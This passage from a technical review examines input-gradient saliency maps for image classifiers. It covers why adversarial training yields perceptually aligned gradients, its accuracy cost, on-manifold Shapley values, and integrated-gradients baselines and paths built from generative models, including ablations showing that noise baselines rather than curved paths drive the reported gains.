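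ImageNet, with its thousand classes, seems to be such a dataset, yet robust ImageNet classifiers are the best-known examples of perceptually aligned gradients, so the signal manifold can't fully explain their alignment. The signal manifold also includes shortcuts. If wolves usually stand on snow in the data, the snow is part of the signal, and a gradient that highlights it satisfies the criterion.

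### Why robust training reduces the off-manifold part

Adversarial training treats all directions alike, so it isn't obvious why it should mainly suppress the off-manifold ones. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a simpler method, which adds the squared length of the gradient to the training loss. That length splits into two parts:

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|\nabla f_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$$

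A classifier needs the on-manifold part to tell images apart, so shrinking that part makes predictions worse, while shrinking the off-manifold part does not. In the two-pixel example, the squared length is 2 for $S_A$, 4 for $S_B$ and 34 for $S_C$, so the penalty selects $S_A$, as weight decay does. A very strong penalty would also shrink $(1, 1)$ and make predictions worse. Srinivas and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that robust training works this way in deep networks.

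The attack used in adversarial training also affects how sparse the gradients are. If an attack can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, it changes a linear score most by moving every pixel by the full amount in the direction of that pixel's gradient, which changes the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |\partial f / \partial x_i|$. Defending against $\ell_\infty$ attacks therefore means keeping the sum of absolute derivatives small, and penalties on such sums tend to set many entries to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the attacks shrink at suitable rates, solutions of a problem closely related to adversarial training approach a classifier that, among all Bayes optimal classifiers, minimizes the average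 sum of absolute derivatives plus a measure of the network's complexity.

The theorem assumes some data density everywhere in the region, so it doesn't directly cover images on a thin manifold. To see what the penalty could do there, suppose the second pixel is always half as bright as the first, so images have the form $(t, t/2)$, and the score should be $2t$.

| Gradient | Squared length | Sum of absolute values | Fraction in tangent space |
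|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.6,\ 0.8)$ | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| $(2,\ 0)$ | 4 | 2 | 0.89 |

Defending against $\ell_2$ attacks favours the first gradient, while defending against $\ell_\infty$ attacks favours the second, which is zero at the second pixel. A dark area in the map of an $\ell_\infty$-trained network may therefore contain plenty of evidence about the class that the network doesn't use because another area provides the same evidence.

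### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested their account on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks. Their three main methods for making the networks robust were penalising the gradient's length, training on noisy images and $\ell_2$ adversarial training. They ran each method at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They then took a 128-dimensional tangent space from an autoencoder, added random noise of a fixed size along it or at right angles to it, and measured how much the networks' outputs changed.

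All three methods gave the same pattern:

| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Moderate | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | About the same | Still high | Perceptually aligned |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | No longer aligned |

This fits the argument about the gradient penalty well. The off-manifold response fell first, and accuracy dropped steeply once the on-manifold response fell too. Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained face recognition networks for alignment. Their attack worked better up to a point and then much worse.

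However, the comparison sets a lower bar than it seems to. If on-manifold and off-manifold noise have the same length, the average squared responses to small noise are proportional to

$$\frac{\varphi^2}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1 - \varphi^2}{d - k}.$$

The first is larger whenever $\varphi$ exceeds the random baseline $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is about 0.20 here. So a network can be more robust off the manifold than on it, in this sense, even though its gradient points mostly off the manifold.

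By the same formula, the standard networks should have had fractions below 0.20, since they responded more to off-manifold noise. But Bordt and colleagues had found fractions above the baseline for a standard CIFAR-10 network. The results may differ because the noise was too large for the formula to hold, or because they used images reconstructed by an autoencoder.

### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

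To measure perceptual alignment without asking people, Srinivas and colleagues compared input gradients with the score, the gradient of the log density of images, which they estimated with diffusion models. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of an image with noise level $\sigma$, the estimate is

$$\nabla \log p(x) \approx \frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The gradient of the data's log-probability points from an image towards a more probable one. The classifier's gradient was compared with it using LPIPS, which measures the similarity of two pictures through the activations of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and agrees well with human judgements.

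On CIFAR-10, the resemblance rose with robustness, peaked in the middle regime and then declined. It followed the same pattern on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, the resemblance rose with robustness across existing adversarially trained networks, but none of them was robust enough to show a decline.

This is better evidence than example maps judged by eye, and it comes from several training methods. But the score is only a proxy for the Bayes optimal gradient. Both lie in the tangent space, though two tangent vectors can be orthogonal. The score gives the direction that would make an image more realistic, not the one that would make one class more likely relative to the others, as the optimal gradient does. The experiments also used gradients of logits, whereas the theory concerns probabilities, and ordinary training does not determine any shift shared by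 all logits.

### The distractor test

Srinivas and colleagues tested whether robust networks also ignore distractors. In a setup inspired by BlockMNIST, they placed the letter A randomly above or below an MNIST digit. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared the effects on the output. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

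The result shows that robust training helps a network ignore an irrelevant object, but not that the signal manifold explains gradients better than the data manifold. The letter is the same in every image, so noise on it is off the data manifold as well. Replacing the letter with an irrelevant second digit would distinguish the two explanations.

### Transformers and larger models

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used full-size ImageNet to study Swin Transformers, which compute attention within small windows of the image. They correlated the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there. The correlation was −0.45 for a standard network, whose gradients tended to be larger in flat regions, and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one.

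They also reversed the experiment by training a network to align its gradient with the image's edges. It classified 35.0% of images correctly under attack, compared with 0% for the standard network and 56.2% for the adversarially trained one. Edge-like gradients therefore contribute to robustness and aren't just a by-product of it. The gradient still correctly describes that network's slope, but it looks like an edge map because they trained it to, and a viewer might mistake the outlines for an explanation of the decision.

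In the largest recent test, *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the edge maps of each image and its gradient matched, across 38 image classifiers and vision-language models. Within groups of comparable models, those with a better match were usually more robust. Ranking models by this match agreed with ranking them by an attack for 83.7% of pairs of models, where guessing would give 50%. Shuffling the positions of the gradient's values lowered agreement to 62.1%, so the spatial pattern matters, not only the sizes of the values.

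The pattern was less reliable for some transformers. Gradients of Swin and two convolutional architectures formed continuous shapes, but those of ViT and XCiT, another transformer, broke up into patches. The vision-language model that best withstood the attack, a ViT, most often ranked fifth of seven in the edge comparison. A fragmented map from a ViT or XCiT may reflect its architecture more than a lack of robustness.

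*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that robust fine-tuning also brings the similarity judgements of two families of large vision models, CLIP and DINO, closer to those of people. This is consistent with the other findings but doesn't test gradients. The two gradient studies measured how closely gradients resemble edges, not what fraction of each gradient lies in the tangent space, so an edge detector would get a perfect score. They show that robust gradients look structured in modern networks too, but not that these gradients lie on a manifold.

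### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. These are accuracies in percent:

| Dataset and network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 89.9 | 79.9 | *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 90.9 | 80.5 | *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), ResNet | 96.3 | 70.8 | *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* |
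| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 64.0 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 84.8 | 76.9 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 86.1 | 78.5 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |

The accuracy losses depend on the strength of the attacks, so the rows aren't directly comparable. According to Srinivas and colleagues, only excessive robustness has to reduce accuracy, so much of the loss should be avoidable. Standard benchmarks measure resistance to strong attacks in any direction, so the networks that score best on them may be more robust than they need to be for explanation.

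Penalising the gradient's length takes less computing time than adversarial training but lowers accuracy about as much. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used this penalty to train a Swin Transformer to 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.2% for adversarial training and 84.2% for standard training. Their method took about 63% of the computing time of adversarial training. It needs smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs fell to 16.9% accuracy under the penalty, while the same architecture with a smooth activation function reached 60.3%.

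Robust networks are also less confident than standard ones. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), they give the right class a probability of about 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while standard networks often give it 95% or more.

Adversarial training also does not improve the maps in every respect. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, it concentrated the gradient on fewer pixels and made the map more stable when the image changed slightly. But on all three datasets, the maps changed more than before relative to the change in the logits. Blurring the feature maps inside the network during adversarial training partly reversed this increase, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNette further, to 66.6%.

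### Explaining one network with another

Someone who must explain a classifier already in use can't just retrain it and show the new network's clearer maps. If the two networks' accuracies are 90.9% and 80.5%, they must give different predictions for at least 10.4% of the images. On ImageNette, they must differ on at least 25.5%. For those images, the new network's map explains a prediction that the original classifier didn't make.

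The retrained classifier may make the same predictions as the original for different reasons. If the classifier in use is $S_C$ and retraining produces $S_A$, the gradient of $S_A$ predicts only a fifth of $S_C$'s response to the faulty camera. Robust training works by removing this kind of sensitivity, so the retrained network is least informative about the weaknesses that someone checking the original would most want to find.

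Peng and colleagues found that averaging the original network's gradients over slightly altered copies of the image improved alignment and the success of their attack without any retraining. As with SmoothGrad, though, the averaged gradients are those of a smoothed version of the classifier, not the original.

Retraining makes more sense for someone studying the images rather than one particular network, because a robust network may be closer to the Bayes optimal classifier if it is still accurate. A hospital that hasn't yet chosen a classifier can also deploy the robust network, so that the maps describe the system its doctors use. It would then have to decide whether clearer maps are worth perhaps eight more wrong predictions per hundred, which is the difference between the two Swin-B networks on ImageNet.

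## Attribution methods that stay close to realistic images

A hospital that can't retrain its classifier can still change which images an attribution method runs it on. Integrated Gradients (IG) with a black baseline collects gradients at darkened copies of an X-ray, and removal-based methods run the classifier on X-rays with parts missing. The classifier wasn't trained on such images. Even a straight line between two realistic points can leave the data manifold. For example, if the manifold is the circle of radius 1, the midpoint between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is 0.29 away from the circle. Several methods therefore try to compare an image only with images near the manifold, usually using a generative model.

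### Filling in missing features

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, start from a function $v(S)$ that gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. A feature's score is the average amount it adds to $v$, over all orders in which the $n$ features could become known:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The usual version fills in the unknown features $\bar S$ with values from randomly chosen data points, whatever the known features are:

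$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x')}\big[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\big]$$

This can produce impossible combinations. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, a person who has never married but whose relationship is "husband". Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, instead draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, as in deletion tests with realistic fills:

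$$v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_S)}\big[f(x')\big]$$

The combinations are now realistic, but a feature that the model ignores can get credit. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if an X-ray has a hospital tag and 0 if it doesn't, and ignores tumours. Half of all X-rays have a tag, half show a tumour, and 90% of those with a tumour have a tag. For an X-ray with both, the average outputs are:

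| Known features | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tag | 1 | 1 |
| Tumour | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, a Shapley value is the average of what the feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Independent filling gives the tag $\tfrac12(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$ and the tumour 0. Conditional filling gives the tag $\tfrac12(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3$ and the tumour $\tfrac12(0.4 + 0) = 0.2$. A radiologist who saw the conditional result might think the classifier uses the tumour, although erasing the tumour would not change its output.

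Frye and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake. If the other features determine a person's sex, anyone can rewrite a model that uses sex as one that infers it from those features. The predictions stay the same, but the usual, off-manifold Shapley value for sex becomes zero. They demonstrated this by fine-tuning a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, with a penalty on any change in output when only the recorded sex changes. The new network agreed with the original for more than 98.5% of people, but its off-manifold value for sex was zero. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

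An auditor who wants to know whether predictions vary with sex should therefore use conditional filling. It is unsuitable for someone who wants to know what would happen if the hospital stopped using tags, because it obscures which feature the classifier depends on. Projecting a gradient onto the tangent space involves the same trade-off.

For a very accurate classifier, the on-manifold values describe the data more than the classifier. If the predicted probabilities are exactly right, $v_{\text{on}}(S)$ equals $p(y \mid x_S)$, the true probability of the class given the known features, which doesn't depend on the classifier. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that uses ten yes-or-no features about other drugs to predict whether people have taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added.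 The results matched the on-manifold values of the single forest. On-manifold values are thus similar to remove-and-retrain tests, which also measure how much information the features contain.

Their best evidence against independent filling comes from an outlier detector. Each normal data point had 20 noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1, and in each outlier the first five readings were of the opposite value. The detector was 100% accurate, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. With independent filling, about a quarter of the explanations failed to at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional filling made far fewer errors. Independent filling did worse because most spliced points mix readings of 0 and 1, so the detector classifies them as outliers whichever features are known. This is an especially hard case for splicing, because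 the detector is designed to respond to unrealistic inputs.

For images, the conditional distribution has to be estimated. Frye and colleagues tried two approaches, training a variational autoencoder to fill in the missing pixels and training a second network to predict the classifier's output from partly masked images. On MNIST, the second network's mean squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for the autoencoder and 0.045 for splicing. This error measures how well each method predicts the classifier's output from the visible pixels. Exact conditional filling would minimize it by definition, so these results don't show that conditional filling gives better explanations.

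### The choice of baseline

In IG, the baseline image plays the same role as the fill in a removal-based method. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, find problems with all the common choices. A uniform baseline gives no attribution to pixels of its own colour, and a blurred baseline gives more weight to fine detail. The most similar training image from another class is often quite different from the image being explained. Expected Gradients averages over many training images, but Shih and colleagues argue that the average often resembles a uniform image because objects appear in different places.

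They wanted to answer questions such as "Why apple and not orange?". Subtracting the map for "orange" from the map for "apple" doesn't help much with a black baseline, because the score for "orange" stays near zero along the whole path. Their baseline is the most similar realistic image that the classifier would call an orange. For an image $x$ and a target class $c$, it is

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde x}\ \|x - \tilde x\| - \log R(\tilde x) - \log P_c(\tilde x),$$

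where $R$ is the probability that an image is realistic and $P_c$ is the classifier's probability for the target class. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones, approximates this baseline. An apple and its baseline would then differ in colour but not in shape, so the map would highlight colour.

This gives the scores a clear meaning, but the map depends partly on the GAN. Shih and colleagues argue that an earlier method's maps were more closely associated with a pretrained generator than with the classifier, so they train the GAN with the classifier built in. When they left the classifier out, the maps failed the randomisation tests. The path from the baseline to the image is still a straight line, so the images in between can be unrealistic even though both ends are realistic.

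### Paths from generative models

IG can follow any smooth path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the image. The score of pixel $i$ is then

$$\Phi_i(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

The scores still add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the path. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that, for a fixed path, this attribution rule is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms including completeness and linearity. Users still have to choose the baseline and the path.

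Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (MIG), follow the surface that a variational autoencoder's decoder $D$ can produce. Among all paths $z(t)$ between the codes of the baseline and the image, they look for the one that minimises

$$\frac12 \int_0^1 \left\|\frac{d}{dt} D(z(t))\right\|^2 dt.$$

This gives a geodesic, the shortest route along the surface. With the decoder $D(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$, the geodesic from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ is a quarter of the unit circle.

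MIG had a lower (better) infidelity than IG on photographs of pets, 1.86 compared with 7.65. Its maps also changed less when the researchers altered photographs to make the IG map resemble that of a different image. On a ResNet-18, the similarity between the maps before and after this attack was 0.91 for MIG and 0.48 for IG. But the attack was designed for IG, and the autoencoder may have removed some of the alterations. The infidelity formula is also designed for slopes, whereas both methods return contributions.

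Zaher and colleagues use a black image as the baseline. An autoencoder trained on photographs can't reproduce a black image well, so they added black images and white images to its training data. The path therefore stays on a manifold that includes black images only because of this addition.

Manifold-Aligned Guided IG (MA-GIG), by Kim, Lim and colleagues, adapts Guided IG, which starts by changing the pixels that have small gradients, to avoid regions where gradients are noisy. Because changing pixels one group at a time produces unrealistic images, MA-GIG instead changes the code of a pretrained variational autoencoder and decodes the results. A small change in the code moves the decoded image along a tangent to the surface formed by the images the decoder can produce.

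Zhang and colleagues use Rectified Flow, which learns a velocity $v(x, t)$ that carries random noise to realistic images. They run the flow backwards from a photograph to find its noise baseline, then add up the gradients on the way forward. The intermediate images are mixtures of noise and photograph, and they explicitly do not claim that the path stays on the data manifold. Retraining the flow on its own start and end points lowered the paper's measure of transport cost and made the maps more stable. The rank correlation between maps from different training runs rose from 0.66 to 0.88. This stability is useful, but it does not guarantee that the maps describe the classifier correctly.

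Two other methods use diffusion models. DDPath, by Lei and colleagues, generates a series of images by removing noise under the classifier's guidance. DiffIG, by Kim, Lee and Choi (2026), trains a diffusion model on random paths and then steers it towards paths with properties the user wants. They report that it matches or outperforms existing path methods.

| Method | Generative model | What the method takes from it |
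|---|---|---|
| MIG | Variational autoencoder | The shortest path along the decoder's surface |
| MA-GIG | Variational autoencoder | A code in which to make the changes |
| Transport flow | Rectified Flow | A noise baseline for each image and the path from it |
| DDPath | Diffusion model | A series of less and less noisy images |
| DiffIG | Variational autoencoder and diffusion model | New paths through the autoencoder's codes |

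In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found serious problems with both diffusion methods. DDPath's published algorithm averages the gradients without multiplying them by the steps between images, so its scores need not add up to the change in output. For $f(x) = x$, it always returns 1, even if $x$ only rises from 0 to 0.5. DiffIG trains its guidance on nearly the same insertion and deletion measure it uses for evaluation. But in DiffIG's own experiments, switching the guidance off preserved 96% to 99% of the best result, while averaging over more paths helped considerably, so the diffusion model's guidance explains little of the gain.

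### A path through the classifier's predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines missing information by the classifier's output, without using a generative model. Its reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, and the method changes the image step by step until the classifier's prediction is close to that reference.

The intermediate predictions follow the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard way to measure distances between probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability turns a prediction into a point on a sphere of radius 1, because the squares add up to 1. The shortest path is then an arc of a great circle. If $\psi_0$ and $\psi_1$ are the square roots of the two predictions and $\theta$ is the angle between them, the path is

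$$s(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha\theta)\,\psi_0 + \sin(\alpha\theta)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{\psi_1 - \psi_0\cos\theta}{\sin\theta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, $u$ is the direction perpendicular to $\psi_0$ pointing towards $\psi_1$, and the squared entries of $s(\alpha)$ are the probabilities. With two classes, the midpoint of this path from 99% to 50% is about 82%, compared with 74.5% on a straight line.

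To follow this path, FRInGe uses the classifier's derivatives to work out how changing the image would affect the prediction. It limits the size of each step and penalises rough, speckled changes. As in IG, the scores are sums of gradients times steps. They add up to the change in the logit between the original image and the last image reached, even if the prediction for that last image isn't quite uniform.

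In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, FRInGe improved most clearly on MAS, which also reflects the size of the attributions. It was only competitive on infidelity and deletion-type measures. Its reference removes the need to decide whether black or grey means "no information". But apart from the penalties on roughness, nothing keeps the images realistic, and an adversarial change can also make a classifier unsure while the object remains plainly visible. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoid paths that depend on the classifier's sensitivity, because the map is supposed to explain that sensitivity.

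### Separating the baseline from the path

When a flow method beats IG with a black baseline, the gain could come from the curved path or simply from replacing black with noise. To separate the two, Kavak and Wachinger write every path from a baseline $x'$ to an image $x$ as a straight line plus a deviation:

$$\gamma(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x + \xi(t), \qquad \xi(0) = \xi(1) = 0$$

By completeness, the scores always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. This total doesn't depend on the deviation $\xi$, so bending the path can only shift attribution between pixels.

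Take $S = x_1 x_2$ with the baseline $(0, 1)$ and the image $(1, 1)$. Along the straight line, the first pixel gets 1 and the second gets 0, because only the first changes. Now let the second pixel brighten temporarily on the way, following $x_2 = 1 + 1.2\,t(1 - t)$. The scores become

$$\int_0^1 x_2\,dx_1 = 1.2 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 x_1\,dx_2 = -0.2.$$

The scores still add up to 1, but the second pixel now has a negative score even though it is equally bright in the baseline and the image. This can happen only when pixels interact, because if the logit is a sum of functions of single pixels, every path between the same two images gives the same map.

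For optimal transport, even this redistribution disappears. Zhang and colleagues chose the flow that turns noise into images with the smallest average squared speed. For a path between fixed ends,

$$\int_0^1 \|\gamma'(t)\|^2\,dt = \|x - x'\|^2 + \int_0^1 \|\xi'(t)\|^2\,dt.$$

The cross term vanishes because the deviation starts and ends at zero. Any deviation therefore increases the objective, so the optimal path is a straight line at constant speed. Optimal transport only pairs each photograph with a noise image, and the result is ordinary integrated gradients (IG) with that noise image as the baseline.

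The cost also does not reliably indicate the quality of a map. Replacing $t$ with $t^2$ along the straight-line path raises the cost by a third but leaves the attributions unchanged.

### Four ablations

Real flows and diffusion models only approximate optimal transport, so their paths bend. Kavak and Wachinger tested whether this helps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 pictures of pets and 1,020 of flowers, each with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They used two image generators, a flow model called PixelDiT and a diffusion model whose paths curve more.

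They evaluated the maps on nine measures. Five assess faithfulness, among them deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation. Three, including the pointing game, compare the map with an outline or box around the object, which was available only for ImageNet and the pets. The ninth, RandomLogit, measures how similar the maps for the correct class and a random other class are, with lower values being better. This made 48 tests for each comparison. The table shows how many of them had a statistically significant winner:

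| Comparison (A against B) | Generator | A better | No significant difference | B better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line against generated path, same two ends | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight line against generated path, same two ends | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Another photograph's noise baseline against the photograph's own, straight lines | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Another photograph's noise baseline against the photograph's own, straight lines | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
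| Straight line from fresh random noise against full generated path | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Straight line from fresh random noise against full generated path | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Straight lines from 16 noise baselines against 16 random paths from one | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

In the last comparison, each pixel on the random paths moved from the baseline to its final value at its own random pace. Both methods used the same number of gradients.

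The paper's summary emphasises that 35 of the 48 PixelDiT tests showed no difference or favoured the straight line, which makes the result for curved paths look more one-sided than it is. The generated path won 13 tests and the straight line won 10. Six of the generated path's wins came from a single faithfulness measure, monotonicity correlation, and six of the straight line's wins came from RandomLogit. With the diffusion model, curvature clearly made the maps worse. The data support the claim that curved paths have no consistent advantage, but not that straight ones are always better.

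The evidence against matching a noise image to each photograph is stronger. Using the noise image from a different photograph improved the deletion score in all 12 settings. This may be because running a generator backwards leaves traces of the photograph in its own noise image, so the two differ too little in some places.

These are some of the averages. Deletion and RandomLogit should be low and the others high.

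| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Pointing game | RandomLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.774 | 0.478 |
| Diffusion path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.613 |
| PixelDiT path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| IG, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
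| 16 random paths from one noise baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.843 | 0.545 |
| IG, average over 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

Averaging IG over 16 noise baselines ranked first on seven of the nine measures. It came second to Input × Gradient on monotonicity correlation and to Guided IG on relevance rank accuracy. The ranking leaves out three methods that only worked on the ResNet. Each baseline consists of random pixel values from a normal distribution, clipped to the range from black to white.

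The winning method used about 16 times as many gradients as the generated paths, and the comparison didn't include generated paths averaged over 16 baselines. Comparing the generated paths with a single noise baseline is fairer. That baseline also had better averages than the diffusion path on all five measures in the table, and it matched or beat PixelDiT.

### How far the verdict reaches

Like other deletion tests, the faithfulness measures have the weakness that they depend on the classifier's response to images unlike its training data. They may also favour noise baselines over black ones. Kavak and Wachinger filled the removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, partly so that the fill wouldn't match IG's black baseline. But that colour is close to the average of the noise. On their scale, from −1 for black to 1 for white, the noise averages 0, and ImageNet's mean colour is −0.03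 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, replacing pixel $i$ with a fill $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the pixel's IG score with $r$ as the baseline, so a baseline close to the fill has an advantage.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Expected Gradients uses training images, whose average is the fill, and still scored lower. However, it also used a rougher approximation of the integral. The explanation matters less for the ablations, which mostly compare one kind of noise with another.

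On the measures that both sides use, Kavak and Wachinger have refuted the claim that flow and diffusion paths are responsible for the better maps. Random noise is about as unrealistic as an image can be, so staying close to realistic images can't explain the gains. Someone who wants a map to describe realistic changes could reject these measures, but then the deletion scores that Zhang and colleagues report for their own method and the insertion and deletion results for DiffIG wouldn't count as evidence for generated paths either.

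In the revised version of their paper, which Kavak and Wachinger cite, Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They state that ideal transport gives the same map as IG from the matched noise image, and they report a similar ablation on CIFAR-10. With a blurred fill, the deletion score was 0.387 for ordinary IG, 0.313 for the flow's path and 0.301 for a straight line between the same endpoints. They conclude that a curved path has no consistent advantage but that the learned baseline helps. However, they compared the learned baseline only with the conventional one, and Kavak and Wachinger's results with swapped baselines suggest that any noise image would have helped as much.

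Kavak and Wachinger did not test MIG or MA-GIG, whose paths stay on a decoder's surface and can curve much more than a flow's paths. Their argument that a path only redistributes credit applies to any path between the same two images, but redistributing it could still improve the attribution. A fair test would compare MIG with a straight line between the same decoded images. Zaher and colleagues did not include this comparison in their measurements. For one photograph, they show that a straight line through the autoencoder's codes gave nearly the same map as the geodesic.

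None of the nine measures tests whether the finished map lies in the tangent space, the criterion that Bordt and colleagues propose. Zaher and colleagues expect a path along the manifold to produce aligned gradients, but the path only determines where the method evaluates the gradients, not which way they point. For example, if the score is $S = x_1 - x_2$ and the path follows the circle from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, every point on the path is realistic and the map is $(-0.4, -0.8)$. The map's fraction in the tangent space at $(0.6, 0.8)$ is 0.18, well below the 0.71 expected for a random direction in the plane.
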